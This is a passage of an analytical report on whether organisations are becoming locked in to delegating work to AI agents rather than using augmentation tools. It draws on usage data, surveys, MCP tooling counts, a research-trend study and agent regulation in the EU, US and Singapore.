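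If automated use had passed the barrier in Arthur's model by August 2025, it should have kept growing. It didn't, which counts slightly against lock-in among chat users. But lock-in was always unlikely among them, because they can switch between delegating and working step by step within one conversation.

The more informative finding is that long-standing Claude.ai users delegated less than new users and worked through tasks with Claude more. Anthropic had expected the opposite a year earlier. If delegating led people to delegate more, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model of skill decay, the long-standing users should have delegated more. By Claude's own assessment, their conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users' did, and about 3 points more often on the same kind of task.

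This still does not show that people delegate less as they gain experience. The experienced users in the sample joined early and may always have been more technical, and the sample excludes people who joined at the same time but later quit. Tracking the same users for a year would largely solve the problem of early adopters differing from later ones, and a separate survey of those who quit would be worthwhile.

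### Delegation outside the chat window

The chat sample covers Anthropic's Free, Pro and Max plans, so it mostly represents individual users. It leaves out other AI companies' customers and much of the work that Anthropic's own customers now delegate. Anthropic wrote in its June edition that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used AI, because more and more sessions were long-running tasks in Claude Code and Cowork.

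Data from chats alone could miss a large rise in automation. Suppose people have 100 chats, 45 of them automated. A year later they again have 100 chats, 45 of them automated, plus 100 sessions with a programming agent, 90 of them automated. The automated share of chats is still 45%, but the automated share of all sessions has risen to 67.5%.

Session counts also hide the amount of work, because a quick question and a job that takes all afternoon each count once. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so an agent is already part of their working week regardless of the trend in the chat series.

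The June edition has better evidence on such differences. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 (no autonomy) to 5 (extreme autonomy). Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of task. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took a single prompt.

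The gap persisted among sessions that used the same class of model, which fits Feng and colleagues' view that developers can set autonomy separately from capability. People who want to delegate may choose Claude Code, so the product may not cause the whole gap. But if the product causes part of it, a well-designed augmentation tool could change how people work without a new model.

### Surveys and their wording

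Unlike one company's usage records, surveys can include people who use other companies' products, or none. But their results depend heavily on the question asked. McKinsey, for example, asked about scaling agents, and 40% of respondents from large organisations reported doing so. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, more than half of businesses were deploying agents with multi-step workflows. Both figures could be right, because a company can deploy an agent in one department without scaling it across the business.

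VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked organisations whether they let agents change production systems without human review, which is closer to real autonomy. The share that allowed this or was preparing to fell from 75% to 56% in a month. If each survey had used a random sample of 100 organisations, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 13 points. But different kinds of organisation may have answered each time. The figures also combine organisations that already allow such changes with those that only plan to and could easily drop their plans.

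Neither explanation for the fall suggests lock-in. If the respondents changed, the survey is too unstable to show a trend. If organisations did withdraw permission that quickly, at least this part of an agent's autonomy is easy to reverse.

| Source | Who pays for it | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | A consultancy that advises companies on AI | Organisations scaling agents | 40% of large ones, 22% of smaller ones |
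| Anthropic | A developer of agents | Businesses deploying agents with multi-step workflows | More than half |
| VentureBeat | A technology news site | Organisations allowing or preparing for unreviewed changes to production systems | 75%, then 56% a month later |
| Progress Software | The vendor of the Domo data platform | Customers using the platform's AI who let agents run workflows automatically | About 5% |

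The results range from 5% to 75%, probably mostly because each organisation counted different things. Consultancies and AI developers also benefit commercially when agents seem common, which may influence the questions they ask even if they report the answers honestly.

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they use AI. The survey is a good source on adoption, but a company that uses AI to draft emails and a company run largely by agents can both answer yes. It would be far more useful for judging lock-in if the Bureau also asked whether the business could do the same work next month without its AI agents.

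### Why records and surveys disagree

Usage records count conversations or sessions, whereas most business surveys count organisations. If 100 companies had 1,000 employees each, and one team of ten in each relied on agents, a survey could find that 100% of companies use agents, although only 1% of employees rely on them.

Managers may also not know how their staff are using AI. In November 2026 Anthropic published a study based on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an account in the Chinese business press, reports that one executive found employees reluctant to admit how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. A survey of executives would miss this use. Usage records would include it, but they wouldn't show that anyone was hiding it.

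In the spring of 2026, Anthropic tried to combine the two methods by surveying Claude users and linking their answers to samples of their sessions, which produced usable data on about 9,700 people. These respondents thought AI could do a larger share of their work than the usage records for their occupations implied. Anthropic suggests this is because the survey reached people who use AI more than average, and because not everybody in an occupation does every task in it.

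The sample was far from typical. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees, and only 12% were women. Still, the study linked answers to behaviour, so it could check the common worry that people who delegate more to AI learn less. It found that 68% of respondents said they learned more with AI, and the figure was about the same among those who delegated most and those who delegated least.

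Anthropic warns that this doesn't rule out a loss of skill, because people were judging themselves. Its own technical staff were less optimistic. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people in August 2025, and *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the study found concern about skills wasting away. Neither result measures skill. Measuring it would require testing how well people work without AI.

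### How companies reorganise around AI

A company that uses agents every day may be able to stop at short notice, but stopping becomes harder once managers have rewritten procedures, left posts empty or let skills lapse. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), the study based on the 66 interviews, is the best evidence so far on how often this happens. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it.

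Huxiu reports that two thirds of the companies had reduced hiring because of AI and nine had cut outsourced work, such as customer service and software development. Only two had eliminated posts through automation and laid people off. Someone tracking only layoffs would therefore have missed the reorganisation at dozens of companies.

Some of the new arrangements would work just as well with augmentation tools. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some companies gave one employee responsibility for a whole workflow, and others moved people to work AI could not do, such as making strategic decisions. Huxiu describes law firms where junior and senior lawyers now review AI-written drafts together so the juniors learn to exercise judgement. A firm could keep these joint reviews if it replaced its drafting agent with a tool for lawyers who write their own drafts.

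Software that employees build for themselves may be harder to give up. Faisal reports that 80% of about 100 AI-built programs in the study automated work that people used to do by hand, such as updating spreadsheets. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, used AI to build one that monitored filtration rates. If nobody else at such a plant can maintain the program, the plant may depend on an AI system to keep it running. The operations manager at a large law firm foresaw this kind of problem and, after working out the costs, abandoned a plan to build a recruitment dashboard with AI.

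The 58 companies all use Claude, and Anthropic chose them for variety, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Interviewees also judged for themselves whether AI was the reason for hiring less, and companies may find AI a more flattering explanation than weak demand.

Anthropic has built agents into its work more than most companies have. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Junior technical posts had become a smaller share of its hiring, and managers put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement when recruiting. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

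People are still closely involved, however. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at the company came from agents waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, connects this to a long-standing idea in safety research that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. He also points out that the study does not address whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

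The new kind of work matters more for lock-in than the six-to-one ratio. If Anthropic's staff spend their days supervising agents, and the company hires people to do that, returning to step-by-step work would mean changing job descriptions as well as software. Anthropic sells agents and employs many of the people who know them best, so it may be an early example of what other companies will do, or a poor guide to them.

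### How long reorganisation lasts

Some ways of building agents into work take much longer to undo than others. An administrator can withdraw an agent's permission in minutes. Rewriting a procedure might take weeks, though most companies revise theirs from time to time anyway. The effects of hiring decisions last much longer. If a company hires no junior staff for three years, it cannot later recruit people with three years' experience of its own systems at any salary.

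This kind of loss builds up without anyone deciding to lock the company in, and it doesn't show in usage records. The records could even show people delegating less while the number who could do the work themselves was falling. Slower hiring is therefore the most worrying interview finding, although it also has the most other possible causes.

### What it would cost to go back

For the Economic Index's February 2026 sample, Claude estimated that people would have needed an average of 184 minutes to do a task without AI and 14 minutes with it, and that users could not have done about 12% of the tasks alone. Giving up AI altogether would clearly be a large loss. But a funder of augmentation tools wants people to switch from one kind of AI to another, and these estimates don't compare those two kinds.

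To illustrate such a comparison, suppose an insurance company's claims department had 30 staff, then adopted agents and stopped replacing people who left. It now has 20 staff. With an augmentation tool, 24 people could handle the same work.

| Cost of switching to the tool | Amount |
|---|---|
| Recruiting and training four people at $30,000 each | $120,000 |
| Retraining the other 20 at $3,000 each | $60,000 |
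| Rewriting procedures and reconnecting software | $100,000 |
| **One-off total** | **$280,000** |
| Four salaries of $75,000, less $150,000 saved on agent fees | $150,000 a year |

Agents are $150,000 a year cheaper to run, but this is not a sign of lock-in, because a department choosing for the first time would face the same difference. The department faces the one-off cost of $280,000 because it has already reorganized. When it still had 30 staff, it would not have needed to recruit anyone, and it would have had to pay for training and new procedures whichever system it chose.

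A usage record would show only that the department uses agents all day, whether the one-off cost was $5,000 or $5 million. The calculation also leaves out customers' freedom to end their contracts with an AI company, because nearly all of the one-off cost arises inside the department.

A foundation with $5 million could pay the one-off costs of 17 such departments, but it could not keep covering their higher running costs. It would do better to look for departments where the tool costs no more to run than the agents and the only obstacle is the cost of switching.

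### Measuring integration directly

Some of the necessary measures exist, at least in part:

| Sign of integration | What to measure | Closest existing source |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten procedures | The share of a company's procedures that need an agent and have no manual alternative | Interviews such as those in *Working with AI* |
| Removed posts | Posts cut or left unfilled because of agents | Employment figures by age and exposure to AI |
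| Lost skills | How well people do the same work without AI, tested every year | Workers' own impressions |
| Cost of going back | What happens to output when a team gives up agents for a tool | Estimates of the time tasks would take without any AI |

The employment figures come from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). The lab and ADP Research publish a dashboard that tracks employment by workers' age and by how exposed their occupations are to AI. The dashboard could reveal a missing generation of junior staff, but not whether agents, augmentation tools or a weak economy caused it. Anthropic's measure of exposure gives a job a higher score if people use AI for its tasks in a more automated way, which might help to distinguish agents from tools. But it measures use, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a company has reorganised.

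Outages of an AI service are a rough but easy test of how much people depend on it. When an agent is unavailable for a few hours, an employer can see which work continues, which waits and which nobody knows how to do. A short outage would make the lasting effects of losing the agent look worse than they are, because people have had no time to adjust. It would also hide some of the effects, because most work can wait an afternoon.

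A trial would be better. Suppose ten teams of ten people, all used to agents, switch to an augmentation tool for four weeks. Another ten teams keep their agents, and ten that have never used agents start using the same tool. Comparing the groups would help to separate explanations that a usage record cannot:

- If the teams that switched do as well as those that kept their agents, going back is cheap.
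- If they match the teams new to the tool but both do worse than the teams with agents, the agents are probably just better for this work.
- If they do worse than the teams new to the tool, they may have lost skills or staff that the tool requires.

The teams would have to be similar at the start, and four weeks is too short to rebuild an expert's skill. The trial would be affordable. If each person costs $2,000 a week and output falls by a third, compensating the employers of the 100 people who switch would cost about $267,000 over the four weeks, not including the tool and the research.

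The result would also provide a threshold. A funder that wanted to move 100 departments with $5 million could offer each $50,000. If trials showed that the typical one-off cost was higher than that, and employers refused to pay the difference, it would be too late for that funder to change how established users work. Neither Anthropic's studies nor the business surveys estimate this cost, so nobody can apply the threshold yet.

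Organisations that have not reorganised should be easier to influence, because they would have to pay for training and new procedures with either kind of AI. By McKinsey's figures, many were still in this position in August 2026, since 60% of respondents from large organisations and 78% from smaller ones did not report scaling agents.

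## Counts of developer tools and research papers

Organisations that have not reorganised around agents can choose an augmentation tool only if somebody builds one. The cost of building one depends partly on developer tooling, meaning the ready-made code, instructions and tests that programmers start from. If that tooling suits agents much better, a small company with a good idea for an augmentation tool may build an agent instead.

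### How tooling makes one kind of product cheap

A start-up that wants to help accountants match invoices with payments will probably begin with a *framework*, a library of code for common jobs such as calling a model and giving it access to files. If the framework runs the model until the work is finished by default, the start-up can build an agent with very little code. To build an augmentation tool, it may have to write its own code to show the accountant a doubtful match, accept a correction and continue from there.

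Tutorials can have the same effect, because programmers copy the examples they find. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), a post on the Agentic AI Foundation's blog, describes a model without access to other software as one that lists steps while "you become its hands". The complaint is fair, since copying text between windows teaches nobody anything, but a programmer who learns from such posts may come to treat everything the user does as a delay to remove. *Skills*, packaged instructions for a particular job, can also set a default, depending on whether they tell the model to finish the job or to stop and ask the user.

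*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* uses the term "software engineering lottery" for a process in which the success of a way of building software with AI depends partly on the tools and expertise engineers already have. This process has increasing returns, because each library a team publishes makes the next product of the same kind cheaper to build.

### Current counts

The largest numbers are for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a common format for connecting AI models to files, databases and other programs. Connecting each of ten AI applications to the same 20 services would take 200 separate connections without a common format. A common format reduces this to 30 connectors, one for each application and each service.

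Programmers usually add MCP to their products with a software development kit (SDK). The Model Context Protocol (2025) blog reported over 97 million SDK downloads a month in December 2025. On July 28, 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog reported close to half a billion a month for the main SDKs, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year.

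Three sources count what programmers have built. For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) searched for public MCP servers, which are programs that offer a service's functions to AI models, and listed every function, or "tool", they contained. For *ADK Arena*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) searched academic conferences, curated lists and GitHub for popular Python agent frameworks. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* has the broadest count, which includes any public project that uses a language model's SDK, whether a chatbot, an agent or an augmentation tool.

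| What they counted | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly downloads of MCP SDKs | December 2025 | over 97 million |
| Monthly downloads of MCP SDKs | July 2026 | 400 to 500 million |
| Public MCP servers | February 2026 | 19,388 |
| Tools on those servers | January 2025 | about 4,900 |
| Tools on those servers | February 2026 | 177,436 |
| Python agent frameworks | mid-2026 | 51 |
| Public GitHub projects that use a language model's SDK | 2025 | 1.1 million, up 178% in a year |

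Stein also looked for traces of coding agents in the servers' records. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude Code accounted for 69% of the AI-assisted servers, Cursor and GitHub Copilot for about 9% each, and OpenAI's Codex for 6%. These shares probably don't represent programming in general, because Anthropic created the protocol and the method finds only coding agents that leave a visible label.

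### What downloads leave out

An SDK's download count can be much higher than its number of users. If five programmers install an SDK on their laptops, that makes five downloads. If their automated tests also install a fresh copy 100 times a day, that adds about 3,000 downloads a month.

Download counts from PyPI, Python's package index, also include downloads by bots, many of which keep spare copies of packages for other users. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), a study of what makes people download software, excluded known bots and compared medians because the averages were volatile. On npm, JavaScript's package index, *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025) identified 577 trivial packages in a sample of 3,220, and 12.3% of those 577 had more than a million downloads a month. Counts can also be inflated deliberately. *How Reliable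 Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (2025) points to a ready-made program for doing this on npm, though there is no sign that anyone has used it on MCP.

Other errors make the numbers too low. Stein's download figures leave out servers that run remotely, copies a company has already stored, and connectors built into chatbots. The figures also count installations rather than uses, so they may mainly show what developers are trying out.

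MCP's growth is probably real all the same, since ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all support it, but the counts measure only adoption. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. This is Stein's most striking trend, but it is hard to read as a sign of delegation because, as Stein points out, an agent's autonomy depends on how someone configures it, not on which tools it has. The same email tool can send a message immediately or wait for the user to read the draft. In a survey of 306 practitioners that Stein cites, 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

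### One protocol for two kinds of product

MCP is a good case for the redeployability test, which asks how far an asset built for agents could serve augmentation tools. A typical exchange has four steps:

1. The AI application asks a server which tools it offers.
2. The server returns a list with a description of each tool and the information it needs.
3. The model chooses a tool, and the application sends the request.
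4. The server carries out the request and returns the result.

This sequence doesn't determine what the person does. A server for the invoice start-up might offer three tools to list unpaid invoices, look up payments and mark an invoice as paid. Its code would be the same whether it was used in an agent or an augmentation tool. In an agent, the model would use all three tools until no unpaid invoices were left. In an augmentation tool, the accountant would open an invoice, the model would look up likely payments, and the accountant would choose one and mark the invoice as paid.

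According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), models can find and use tools automatically, but the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". *Tools* recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a request, so a developer can leave the person out and still comply. Applications can also ask for approval of each action or let users approve safe operations in advance.

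A tool does not count as an augmentation tool just because it asks the user for approval. On Feng and colleagues' scale, someone who only clicks "allow" is an approver, one level from an observer. But MCP also has parts that suit a more active user. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lists prompts, which the user picks from a menu, and resources, such as the contents of a file, which the application attaches.

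The July 2026 version made both kinds of product easier to build. A tool can now stop halfway, prompt the user for a decision and continue with the answer, even on servers that keep no record of the conversation. The database company Supabase had wanted this so that users could confirm before its tools deleted data. The release also made an official extension of Tasks, which Amazon's cloud business contributed for long-running agents.

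Some companies already use MCP for work that people direct. The design company Figma describes users bringing AI-generated designs onto its canvas and refining them with colleagues. At Honeycomb, which helps engineers monitor software, agents make nearly 20% of interactive queries each month, so people presumably still make most of them.

MCP's rules are also fairly short-lived. The maintainers plan a new version every six months, with the next due on March 30, 2027. They promise to keep outdated features working for at least twelve months. Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025, so builders of augmentation tools do not depend on one company. MCP therefore scores high on scale and redeployability and low on lifetime. Its half a billion downloads a month are not a sign of lock-in to agents, because augmentation tools can use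 the protocol too.

### The parts that assume delegation

Developer tools favour agents more clearly when they leave no place for a person, though some of this is easy to change. For example, Claude Code has a mode that skips permission requests, but users can leave it off.

Tests are harder to adapt. To compare the 51 frameworks, Huang and colleagues made every agent take a task description and a folder as input and return a solution. They then ran the agents on four benchmarks that cover repairing software, using tools in a conversation, coordinating several tools and working through a command line. This was a sensible way to compare agents, but excellent features for letting users edit a plan would not have improved a framework's results.

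Developers have good reason to improve whatever raises their framework's benchmark score. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers keep concentrating on automation probably partly because benchmarks focus narrowly on completing tasks autonomously. They propose tests in which a user works with the agent, similar to the evaluations of human-AI teams that could also supply training environments.

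Skills would be worth counting for the same reason. Stein suggests tracking them because they describe specific jobs, whereas a general tool such as a web browser could be used for anything. A researcher could draw a random sample of public skills every six months and record what share include an instruction for the model to stop and wait for a person's decision. A fall in that share would be better evidence of increased delegation than download counts.

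### A study of research papers

Research on augmentation supplies ideas and trained people to companies that might build augmentation tools, so a decline in that research could be an early sign that time to change course is running out. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure such a decline. It used OpenAlex, a public database of research, to find about 8,000 papers on both AI and human-computer interaction, taking the 2,000 most recent "high-impact" papers from each year between 2023 and 2026 (through March 9).

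They then gave each title and abstract to a language model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. The model divided a probability of 100% among three descriptions of the paper's aim:

- making interaction efficient and seamless and reducing users' effort
- improving machine autonomy and AI agents
- preserving people's control over their own thinking and preventing them from relying too much on automation

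Xu and colleagues kept only the 1,223 papers for which one description received at least 70%. Among these, work defending human control fell from 19.1% in 2025 to 13.1% in early 2026, while work on machine autonomy roughly doubled to 19.6%, a shift they call an "agentic takeover". The remaining 67.3% of the early 2026 papers aimed at seamless interaction.

The numbers are too small for such a strong conclusion. If the 1,223 papers were spread evenly over the four years, each year would have about 306, and the fall would be from roughly 58 papers to 40. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. The 2026 papers also come from a period of less than ten weeks, so one large conference or special issue could affect the result. Xu and colleagues reply that publication schedules don't generally favour one of the three aims, but they don't test this.

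The classifier is a bigger problem. Two experts labelled 200 of the papers, agreed on 75% of them and settled the rest by discussion. The classifier matched 87% of their final labels, but labelling every paper "seamless interaction" would have matched 79% of them. The classifier identified only 15 of the 29 papers on machine autonomy and put most of the others under seamless interaction, because papers on agents often describe them as saving users effort.

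A change in wording could therefore look like a change in research. If 20 of every 100 papers are about autonomy and the classifier finds half of them, the measured share is 10%. If researchers then use the word "agent" more plainly and the classifier finds nearly all of these papers, the measured share nearly doubles, although the true share is still 20%.

The share of papers defending human control can also fall while their number grows. If they rose from 100 to 140 while the field doubled, their share would drop from 19% to about 13%. The study tracks shares rather than numbers of papers, so it cannot rule this out. Its figures also show that 2025 was a brief high point for such work, which suggests researchers' interests can change quickly in either direction.

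### How settled the tooling is

*When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, from September 2026, is more optimistic about changing course. It argues that alternative paths are possible, especially where standards and ecosystems are not yet fully consolidated. Its recommendations for Europe include open development environments, interfaces that work across products, and new benchmarks.

The argument is conditional and does not identify which areas are still open. It is also mainly about Europe's dependence on particular suppliers. A company that replaced one supplier's agents with another's would escape that kind of dependence without changing how its staff work with AI.

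Connections between models and other software look fairly settled because so many products support MCP, but MCP serves augmentation tools as well as agents. Agent frameworks look unsettled, since Huang and colleagues found no dominant one. The best agents solved up to 80% of the tasks in a benchmark, while the median framework solved 32%. That gives new frameworks a chance, but competition among agent frameworks does not prove that there is room for augmentation.

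### Building the same product twice

A funder needs to know how much more it costs to build an augmentation tool than an agent for the same job. The most direct way to find out is to have small teams build both. Each team would get the same model and the same brief, such as matching 200 invoices with payments at a fixed level of accuracy. The agent would do the matching alone, while the tool would help an accountant who makes the decisions. Half the teams would build the agent first and half the tool, because building one version makes the next easier. They would record their time, their spending and any code they had to write because no library provided it.

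Huang and colleagues have shown that part of this can be automated. They replaced the human programmer with a coding agent, which had five minutes to read a framework's documentation, write an agent, test it and repair it. Each agent cost between $0.60 and $3.40 to write, and 57% of the attempts passed the checks. An attempt passed if the new agent could run on a benchmark, whether or not it could solve the tasks.

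They priced only agents, so no one has yet compared the cost with that of augmentation tools. The same procedure could produce a first draft of an augmentation tool for a similar sum. But an automatic check can establish only that the tool runs. Testing whether it helps an accountant requires accountants, or simulated users realistic enough to replace them.

### Whether AI coding tools have lowered the cost

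Writing code clearly takes less effort than it used to. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* cites a survey in which 82% of professional developers spent less time writing code, and experiments with 4,867 developers in which an AI assistant increased completed tasks by 26%. It also cites a trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had sped them up. These studies tested earlier tools, and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

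Some of the saving is lost to extra work. In a study described in the same chapter, about 304,000 AI-written changes to public software introduced about 485,000 problems. Most were minor flaws in style or structure, but 24% of the problems that the researchers tracked were still in the latest version they examined. A small team would have to find and fix the problems that mattered.

Cheaper code can affect the two kinds of product differently, as an invented example shows. A team costs $12,000 a week. An agent takes it four weeks of coding, including automated tests. An augmentation tool takes eight weeks of coding, because it needs screens where people can inspect and correct the work, plus two weeks of trials with users. Then coding becomes four times as fast, while the trials take as long as before:

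| | Agent | Augmentation tool | Extra cost of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $48,000 | $120,000 | $72,000 |
| After | $12,000 | $48,000 | $36,000 |

The tool's extra cost over the agent has halved in dollars, even though the tool has gone from two and a half times the agent's cost to four times. The dollar difference is a better indicator than the ratio of whether the window is closing, because it is what a funder would have to pay. If a foundation spread $5 million over 100 such tools, the $50,000 for each would not have covered the difference before, but now it would. The threshold for moving established users can therefore apply here too. If the extra cost per tool is above $50,000, the window for changing tooling has closed for that foundation unless builders pay the rest.

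Faster coding also reduces the value of existing libraries. If a shared library of correction screens saved four weeks of coding on each tool at the old speed, it would be worth $48,000 per tool at that speed and $12,000 at the new one. Agent builders' existing libraries should lose value in the same way. In Arthur's model, each earlier adopter would then add less to the technology's value for later adopters, so a lead would be easier to overcome.

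Coding agents might instead reproduce patterns from the code they were trained on. When Huang and colleagues withheld all reference material, 33% of the resulting agents still ran and actually used the framework, so the model's training data evidently covered some of these libraries. It would not cover a new library for augmentation. Access to a framework's source code raised the figure only to about 40%, which suggests that prior training on a framework is useful but reading the code can replace it. However, all 51 frameworks were already public and popular, so a library that no model has been trained on would be a harder test.

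The full comparison would be affordable. At the faster speed in the example, each team would need five weeks and $60,000 to build both versions, so eight teams would cost $480,000. Repeating the comparison every year with the same brief would show whether the extra cost was rising or falling.

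## How laws and standards define AI agents

The law also affects the cost of offering an augmentation tool. A legal text can disadvantage such a tool in two ways, whether or not its drafters meant it to.

A legal definition of AI can lead officials to treat agents as the standard case when they write other rules. If a law describes AI as software that acts on someone's behalf, officials who later write rules on record-keeping, insurance or public purchasing will have that kind of software in mind. Vendors might then have to state on a purchasing form which actions their product can take without approval, and a developer whose product takes none could have trouble getting it accepted.

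A law or standard can also impose requirements that only some designs can meet cheaply. If a qualified person has to review every decision, a company that uses an agent may have to hire one, while a company that uses an augmentation tool already employs one. An expensive yearly audit could instead favor agents if they have far more customers to share the cost.

### The EU's definition of an AI system

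The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online edition of the Act's definitions, describes an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

Software that recommends a repair to a technician meets this definition, and so does software that orders the part itself. The phrase "varying levels" covers both without treating either as normal. The drafters wanted this breadth, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12*, a copy of the explanatory text for the definition, says the wording should give legal certainty while leaving room for rapid technological change. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) add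 that nobody should apply the definition mechanically. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

The EU's AI Act does not define agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* gives the preliminary view that agents are "not a separate category" and that the existing definitions cover them. It adds that a model's autonomy, or its use of other software, can be decisive when regulators designate it as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the company that develops the model. Since the same model can power both agents and augmentation tools, these duties may raise the cost of both.

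Some duties apply to both agents and chatbots. Since August 2, 2026, developers have had to design AI systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on this and other transparency duties in July. The guidelines name agents and chatbots as examples, according to *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation. An on-screen notice costs developers little for either type of system.

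### What the EU means by human oversight

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". High-risk uses include recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, reject or reverse its output, and stop it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each step. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a list of suspects, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In other cases, a person who can monitor the system and stop it might be enough. Article 14 therefore protects people's ability to intervene in an agent's work, which is different from their ability to do the work themselves.

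Other parts of the Act are more helpful to augmentation tools. Oversight has to match the system's level of autonomy, so a more autonomous product may need more oversight. Companies that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company that keeps such people would probably find it easier to go back to working without agents.

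Article 6 exempts some products in the listed areas from the high-risk rules, such as products that only do preparatory work or improve something a person has already finished. An editing tool for a recruiter's own notes could qualify. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which rules out many of the tools that would help most with judging applicants.

### Federal standards and state laws in the United States

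US federal texts on agents are mostly voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme for agent standards in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says the programme aims to ensure that agents are "widely adopted with confidence", and warns that adoption could stall if people doubt agents' reliability or if agents cannot work with other systems. NIST plans to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on security and identity.

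The identity work covers agents' credentials and permissions. NIST staff set out the problem in a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. The work was still under way in late October, when *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) appeared as the second post in a series on the subject.

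An augmentation tool that acts only when its user clicks can often rely on the user's own login. But if banks or government agencies started accepting only software with an agent identity, developers of augmentation tools would have to add one. The law firm Pillsbury expects that agent standards may eventually influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions. A voluntary standard could therefore gain some of the force of law without a vote in Congress.

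A separate federal definition would also exclude augmentation tools that wait for their user's decision. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines "super intelligence agents" as systems that interact with an environment and "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal". Its advice is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with limited human supervision.

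California's Assembly Bill 316, in effect since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't define agents separately, but it removes a defence that would be most tempting to a company that had let an agent work unsupervised.

In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Companies that use it must give people notice and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out. A company avoids these duties if the technology only assists a person who knows how to interpret its output, reviews that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. As adopted, the rules give companies already using such technology until January 2027 to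 comply.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Infocomm Media Development Authority [IMDA], 2026) is the most detailed of these texts on how people and agents should share work. It describes agentic systems as ones that can "plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives", but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is.

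The framework separates what an agent is permitted to do from how freely it can decide what to do. One agent might have access to a company's payment system but follow a fixed procedure, while another might choose its own steps but only be able to read files. The distinction is useful to lawmakers because a rule aimed at every product with access to payments would also catch an augmentation tool that prepares a payment for its user to send.

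IMDA adapts Feng and colleagues' scale into four levels of human involvement. At the lowest level of autonomy, the "agent proposes" and the human directs and approves every step. At the highest, the agent works without approval and people may check its actions afterwards. Even the level closest to an augmentation tool starts with the agent proposing something, so a product in which the person makes the first attempt and the AI comments on it has no obvious place on the scale. This is a mild example of one design becoming the default assumption, though that may be unavoidable in a document about agents.

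The framework holds the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, accountable for what the agents do. It recommends human approval at important points, such as before an agent permanently deletes data or makes a payment, but describes continuous oversight of every workflow as "impractical at scale". For complicated decisions, it suggests letting people edit an agent's plan instead of just accepting or rejecting it. It also recommends that companies regularly check that approvals still work, since people tend to trust a system too much once it has performed well.

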